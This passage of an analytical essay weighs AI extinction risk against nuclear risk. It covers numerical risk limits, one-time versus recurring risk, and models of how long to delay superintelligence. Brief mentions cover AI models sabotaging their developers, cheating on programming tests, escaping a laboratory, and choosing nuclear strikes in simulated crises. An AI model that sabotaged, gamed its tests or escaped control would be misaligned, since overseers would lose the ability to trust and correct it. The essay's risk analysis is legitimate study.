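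As of late 2026, no leading AI company or government appears to have adopted a numerical ceiling on the probability of extinction. The companies mostly use verbal ratings and lists of dangerous abilities. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework has "High" and "Critical" levels of ability, each of which requires stronger safeguards. In a 2025 report on the danger of sabotage by its own models, Anthropic judged the risk very low but not negligible. Under the European Union's 2025 code of practice, each AI developer is expected to decide in advance what risk it will accept, but the code gives no figure. California's 2025 law on advanced AI defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, but it sets no maximum probability for such harm.

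Verbal ratings can hide disagreement about how large a risk is. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, a Pentagon review gave the plan a "fair chance" of success. The officer responsible for the phrase meant about 30%, but Kennedy's advisers took it as encouragement. When a company calls a risk "low", one reader may take that to mean one in 100 and another one in a million.

### Whether a number would help

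Critics of numerical limits can reasonably object that a risk estimate gives false assurance unless it rests on a sound model. Bethe could dismiss ignition because he understood how hot air gains and loses energy. AI researchers have no comparable understanding of an AI system's aims. A company that had to stay below a limit could adjust its assumptions until its estimate came out slightly under it, and outsiders would struggle to prove the estimate wrong. Buck's story, in which the calculated risk is just below the limit, would be a poor example for any regulator to follow.

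Risk estimates can be too optimistic even in a mature field. Worldwide, at least five power reactors have melted down in about 20,000 reactor-years. That is about one per 4,000 reactor-years, which is worse than the American guideline of one per 10,000. Regulators can correct their models after such accidents, which would be impossible after an extinction.

People can also control a danger without calculating it. In 1974 a committee of biologists feared that some experiments combining the DNA of different organisms could create a dangerous germ. They asked colleagues to suspend those experiments, and their colleagues complied. The next year, a conference at Asilomar in California allowed most of the research to resume under strict rules and banned the most hazardous experiments. The biologists relaxed many of the rules later, as evidence of safety accumulated. Paul Berg, who led the committee,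 said in 2007 that they had overestimated the danger but had been sensible to be careful while they lacked data. A pause like this is easier to arrange among a few hundred scientists who depend on public grants than among rival companies and states.

The objection is much stronger against a claim that AI is safe enough than against a claim that it is not. If the limit were Compton's three in a million, the superforecasters' median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100, 0.4%, would be over a thousand times the limit, and Hubinger's 10% would be over thirty thousand times the limit. Either estimate could be a hundred times too high and the risk would still exceed the limit. A company that claimed a risk of one in 10 million would also have to show that the chance of a serious mistake in its own reasoning was about that small. Under Aaronson's limit of 2%, the superforecasters' estimate would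 pass and Hubinger's would fail, so the choice of limit would matter as much as the estimate.

Compton judged the risk of a project he was working on, just as people at AI companies rate the dangers of their own models. Kent thought that experts with no stake in an experiment should help set the limit on its risk, well before anyone was ready to run it.

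## A risk that recurs every year and a risk run once

Compton's limit, if he really set one, applied to a single test. Once the first bomb had exploded without igniting the air, nobody had to ask again whether a bomb of that size would do so. The danger of nuclear war began with the same bomb and has lasted as long as the weapons have.

Nick Bostrom named these two kinds of risk in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A state risk comes from being in a dangerous condition, and it grows with the time spent in it. A transition risk, which Bostrom called a step risk, comes from moving to a new condition, and it ends if the move succeeds. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives asteroids as an example of a state risk and AI as perhaps the clearest example of a transition risk.

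### What delay does

War might start in any year that nuclear weapons exist, so there is a reason to reduce a state risk like this one as soon as possible. If the danger of superintelligence lies in building it, waiting ten years to build it does not add ten more chances of disaster. But waiting makes the step safer only if somebody uses the time to reduce the danger.

A pause in AI training could even make the step more dangerous if chips kept improving in the meantime. *Superintelligence 27*, part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, summarises his worry that faster computers would let developers build a powerful system by brute force while understanding it less. The system might then improve more abruptly, and small, careless projects would have a better chance of building one.

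Opponents of delay add that safety researchers need advanced systems to study, and may need those systems' help with the research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reply that if developers go twice as fast, researchers have half as long to learn from each generation of systems before a more capable one replaces it. Much safety research also consists of testing whether a system is becoming too dangerous to release, which is of little use if the developer is under too much competitive pressure to stop.

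### Five per cent once, or 0.01% a year

Suppose that building superintelligence carries a single 5% risk of killing everyone, and that nuclear war carries a 0.01% risk of doing so each year. The accumulated nuclear risk equals the AI risk after n years, where

(1 − 0.0001)^n = 1 − 0.05

so n = ln 0.95 / ln 0.9999, or about 513 years. Building superintelligence would then be as dangerous as living with nuclear weapons from the early 1500s until now. The table shows how many years it takes for the two risks to match under other assumptions.

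| One-time risk from AI | Nuclear extinction risk of 0.001% a year | 0.01% a year | 0.1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 401 | 40 | 4 |
| 1% | 1,005 | 100 | 10 |
| 5% | 5,129 | 513 | 51 |
| 10% | 10,536 | 1,054 | 105 |

The answer changes roughly in proportion to each figure. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' median estimates of extinction risk were 0.4% by 2100 for AI and about 0.001% a year for nuclear war. At that rate, the nuclear risk would take about 400 years to add up to the AI risk.

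The comparison changes a lot if we count expected deaths among people now alive instead of the chance of extinction. If a nuclear war has a 1% chance of happening each year and would kill 2 billion people, the expected toll is 20 million a year. A one-time 5% chance that superintelligence kills all 8 billion people has an expected toll of 400 million, which equals 20 years of the nuclear risk. Counting this way makes the argument for hurrying much stronger, if superintelligence would prevent nuclear war, but it means treating extinction as no worse than the same number of deaths spread over many disasters.

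### How long to wait

The 513 years measure how large the AI risk is, not how long to postpone it. The right delay depends on how fast the risk falls during the wait. With the figures above, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the AI risk from 5% to below about 4.99%, because the extra year adds a nuclear risk of only about 0.01%.

Binder worked out the general rule in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, assuming that a successful superintelligence would end all other risks of extinction. Let p be the yearly background risk, s the share of the remaining AI risk that research removes each year, and x the AI risk at the moment. Another year of waiting lowers the AI risk by s × x and costs about p × (1 − x). The two balance when

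x = p / (p + s)

and humanity should launch the system once the AI risk has fallen to that level.

| Background risk a year (p) | Share of AI risk removed each year (s) | Launch when the AI risk reaches | Wait, starting from 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 10% | 0.1% | about 37 years |
| 0.1% | 10% | 1% | about 15 years |
| 1% | 10% | 9% | none |
| 0.01% | 1% | 1% | about 160 years |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 9% | none |

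In the top row, waiting 37 years cuts the total risk from 5% to about 0.5%, counting the nuclear risk in the meantime. Slower research makes the best wait longer, until progress becomes so slow that waiting is pointless. If superintelligence would remove only half of the background risk, only that half belongs in the formula, which strengthens the case for waiting.

Binder also points out that if the background risk never falls below some fixed level, humanity should eventually launch even a very dangerous system, since humans will otherwise die out sooner or later. This is true but gives little reason to hurry, because at a background risk of 0.01% a year, the chance of extinction takes about 6,900 years to reach 50%.

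Governments may be less patient. Binder's example is a government threatened by nuclear war that cares more about its own survival than humanity's. If it sees a 1% yearly chance of its own destruction and research removes a tenth of the AI risk each year, it should launch when the AI risk falls to 9%. Suppose humanity's yearly background risk is only 0.1%, so humanity should wait until the AI risk falls to 1%. A new safety technique that cut the AI risk from 12% to 6% would then lead the government to launch far too early for humanity, so publishing the technique could increase the danger.

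Bostrom judged in 2014 that the background risk was low compared with the risk from AI. *Superintelligence 27* reports an objection from Kenzi Amodei. Astronomers can detect about 10^22 stars but have seen no sign of alien civilisations, so something seems to stop life from spreading through space. It is probably not hostile AI, because an AI that spread through space would be as visible as its makers. Amodei takes this as a reason to worry more about dangers that come before AI. Readers replied that an AI might destroy its makers without spreading through space, or that the obstacle might be the origin of life, which humanity's ancestors passed long ago. The absence of visible aliens is too ambiguous to justify a particular value of p.

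### Whether the danger ends with the step

This arithmetic assumes that people face the danger from AI once. In his 2026 paper, Bostrom also assumes a single launch, but he calls that a simplification and says superintelligence may arrive through many gradual advances. He expects his main points to hold anyway, but they hold only if the risk falls to almost nothing afterwards.

The philosophers Simon Friederich and Leonard Dung think AI alignment may be a long, uneven process with no clear moment of success, whereas AI companies often present it as a mainly technical problem that they can solve before building the most powerful systems. Rendall summarizes their view by comparing alignment to curing all disease rather than just polio. A vaccine can eradicate one virus, but doctors will always face new infections and drug resistance. Developers may likewise have to align each new kind of AI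 system, and keep it aligned as people find new uses for it.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that AI poses several separate dangers, any of which could appear long after the first system that matches humans at everything. Even if that system were safe, a later, more capable one might not be. Perfectly obedient AI could still help a dictator take over the world, or frighten a rival into starting a preventive war. Competition might also lead people to hand over power to AI systems gradually, until they could no longer take it back. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* similarly rejects the idea that everything depends on whether alignment succeeds.

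*Why solving alignment is likely a category mistake* compares hoping to solve alignment to expecting a paper called "The Solution to Geopolitical Stability". A reader objected that an automated system that was good at maintaining stability would be a solution. The main question seems to be whether aligned AI systems can reliably keep their successors aligned. If they can, the risk should fall quickly after the first success. If they can't, people will have to keep repeating the work, and one failure may be enough to cause extinction.

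Suppose AI carries a 0.5% risk of extinction in its first year. If the yearly risk stays the same, the total reaches about 5% in ten years and 39% in a hundred. If the yearly risk instead falls by a tenth each year, the total levels off at about 5%. A transition risk can therefore be a state risk that declines fast enough. Anyone who treats AI as a one-time risk has to explain why its yearly risk would decline like that, when the nuclear risk has persisted for 81 years.

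The philosopher David Thorstad is sceptical of a similar hope about all dangers to humanity, that a short period of high risk will lead to lasting safety. According to *Summary*, an EA Forum post about his work, he considered three arguments for this hope and found none convincing. One is that humanity's wisdom will catch up with its power, a claim he thinks nobody has stated precisely. In the version he examines, the later risk has to be below 1% a century, or about 0.01% a year. That is the same as the illustrative nuclear risk, so "lasting safety" in this sense would still allow a danger about that large.

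### The ladder in the dark

In Yudkowsky and Soares's ladder analogy, each rung pays five times as much as the one below it, except the top rung, which is fatal. The analogy gives a different reason why a single fatal step could resemble the nuclear case.

Suppose each new rung has a 5% chance of being the fatal one and multiplies the company's money by five if it isn't. A company that counts its own destruction only as the loss of its money will climb as long as 5 × (1 − h) is greater than 1, where h is the chance that the next rung is fatal. It will therefore accept any risk below 80%, and will readily accept 5%. But after ten rungs, the chance that everyone is dead is about 40%. Each further year of nuclear deterrence similarly adds a risk that can seem acceptable by itself but accumulates over time.

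A safe record offers some reassurance about deterrence, but not about the ladder. Each year without nuclear war is slight evidence that the yearly risk is low, and next year's risk is probably similar to this year's. On a ladder with 20 rungs, where one rung is fatal and each is equally likely to be it, the chance that the next rung is fatal starts at 5%, rises to 10% after ten safe rungs and reaches 50% after eighteen. A company reassured by its unbroken record would become more confident as the danger grew.

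The ladder image fits only if one of the rungs is fatal, which is what people dispute about superintelligence. It also leaves out what companies can learn by testing a system before they release it. Bostrom models such tests by assuming that a system with a risk r of causing a catastrophe fails each test with probability r. A system with a 20% risk would pass 80% of its tests on average, and one with a 10% risk would pass 90%, so a few passes hardly distinguish them. Repeated tests are better at detecting systems that would almost certainly cause a disaster. He concludes that using test results to decide when to launch is better than fixing a delay in advance, provided that decision-makers are willing to act on bad results.

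### Time to learn

Governments learned to handle nuclear weapons largely from incidents that frightened them without killing millions. The Cuban missile crisis led to the hotline, and two bomber crashes led to stricter limits on accidental explosions. Toby Ord said in an interview with Andy Fitch that an existential catastrophe leaves no such chance to learn. Scientists might run a thousand trials to measure a 1% risk, because they need about ten failures to estimate it well, but they can't observe even one human extinction. Ord also warns that institutions that believed they must never fail even once might become so protective that they did lasting harm themselves.

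AI does provide smaller failures to learn from, such as models that cheat on programming tests. These lessons are useful as long as they still apply to systems that people can't switch off.

The nuclear powers took considerable risks while learning about their weapons, and the danger was greatest early on. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that arms races are most dangerous at the start, when leaders misunderstand the new weapons. Before the First World War, leaders thought that railways and fast-firing artillery favoured the attacker, and they hurried into a war in which both helped the defender. In the 1950s, Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in bombers and missiles. The United States had already had the bomb for 17 years when the Cuban missile crisis began.

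AI developers may have much less time. Ord mentioned a 2016 survey of more than 300 machine-learning researchers, who on average gave a 50% chance that AI would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2061, and a 10% chance by 2025. Recent forecasts are far shorter. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, forecasts when a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for this from late 2029 to mid-2028. A later update shortened the group's forecasts slightly again, and better modelling and evidence made the group somewhat more confident in them.

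Others are more sceptical about what such dates mean. In a July conversation with Wiblin (2026), Ord listed 14 mistakes people make when thinking about AI timelines. If organisations change as slowly as Kapoor and colleagues expect, society has more time to adjust to AI in hospitals and offices. Slow adoption is less reassuring about loss of control, because a sufficiently capable system might escape from a laboratory before the rest of the economy had adopted it.

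A short timetable leaves little time for safety research. If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, as in the waiting example, a 5% risk falls to about 4% after two years and 1.7% after ten. The AI Futures Project moved its dates twice in 2026, so no particular year is reliable, but a government can't assume it has the 17 years it took to put locks on nuclear weapons.

### Whether AI could end the nuclear danger

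Some advocates of speed cite the nuclear risk as a reason to build superintelligence sooner. They argue that human institutions have failed to remove the danger and that it accumulates every year. Bostrom expects that an aligned superintelligence could advise leaders on the likely results of their decisions and help them coordinate to avoid war. It might also design missile defences, or ways to verify disarmament that no government has thought of. If it made nuclear war practically impossible, building it sooner would spare the world some years of nuclear risk.

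Launching AI earlier does little to reduce the risk of nuclear extinction. If that risk is 0.01% a year, launching ten years earlier avoids about 0.1%, so waiting is better if ten more years of safety research would cut the extinction risk from AI by more than that. The case for speed is stronger if the aim is to prevent all large nuclear wars, including those that humanity would survive, as the 20-year comparison shows.

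It is also unclear how superintelligence would end the danger. Its advice would help only if leaders followed it. A system that let one country disarm all the others might end it, but rivals would have a strong motive to attack before the system was ready. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a small lead would give any country that much power, and they expect rivals to steal the models of whoever is ahead. Several countries might then have both superintelligence and nuclear weapons.

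Governments can reduce the nuclear danger in other ways, such as keeping missile submarines far from an enemy's coast. These measures would also make it easier to wait for safer AI. In the table on waiting, lowering the background risk from 0.1% to 0.01% a year means humanity should wait for an AI system ten times as safe.

### Whether AI could make nuclear war more likely

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe three ways AI could weaken mutual assured destruction. Swarms of autonomous weapons could attack command centres or nuclear weapons, perhaps without crossing a clear line that would justify a nuclear reply. Better analysis of intelligence could reveal where submarines and mobile missiles are, and even a false belief that an enemy had found its submarines could push a government towards firing early. AI could also speed up military decisions so much that leaders have too little time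 to use a hotline.

An AI Frontiers article argues that the public worries about the wrong version of this danger. It expects no government to let a machine decide whether to use nuclear weapons, because political leaders do not like to give up their most important decision. Language models used nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises in a King's College London study. But in 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision, and a review of more than 9,000 AI-related requests from the Chinese armed forces found none for making nuclear decisions.

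According to the article, AI will still probably make people more likely to start a nuclear war. China has deterred the United States with about 16% as many warheads, but few leaders would feel safe with 16% of a rival's AI capability. Because it is harder to measure how a rival's AI would perform in battle than to count its missiles, governments may exaggerate the threat. AI also helps guide gliding missiles around radar and defences, which could cut the time leaders have to decide from 15–30 minutes to less than ten.

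Both arguments rest more on possibilities than on measured effects. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that AI might also make military decisions more reliable, and a better warning system could have dismissed the false alarms of 1979 and 1983 sooner. A first strike would have to destroy nearly all of the submarines at once, so finding some of them is not enough. Warning times were already very short before the INF Treaty, which banned missiles that could arrive in about ten minutes. But that treaty has lapsed, and a leader who keeps control of the launch decision may still base it on wrong information from AI.

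Bostrom thinks that if death rates change sharply around the time the most powerful AI becomes possible, they are more likely to rise than fall, partly because AI could trigger a major war. In his model, doubling the death rate makes the best pause before launch somewhat shorter. Shortening the pause is the right response for someone who can't affect the new danger. But if the race to build AI is what makes war more likely, slowing the race lowers both the risk of war and the risk from AI.

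How much this matters depends on whether the disaster is extinction or a large nuclear war. Suppose competition over AI triples the yearly risk of each for ten years. With the illustrative figures used earlier, the chance of nuclear extinction over the decade rises from 0.1% to 0.3%, which is still small beside a 5% risk from AI. But the chance of a large nuclear war rises from about 10% to 26%.
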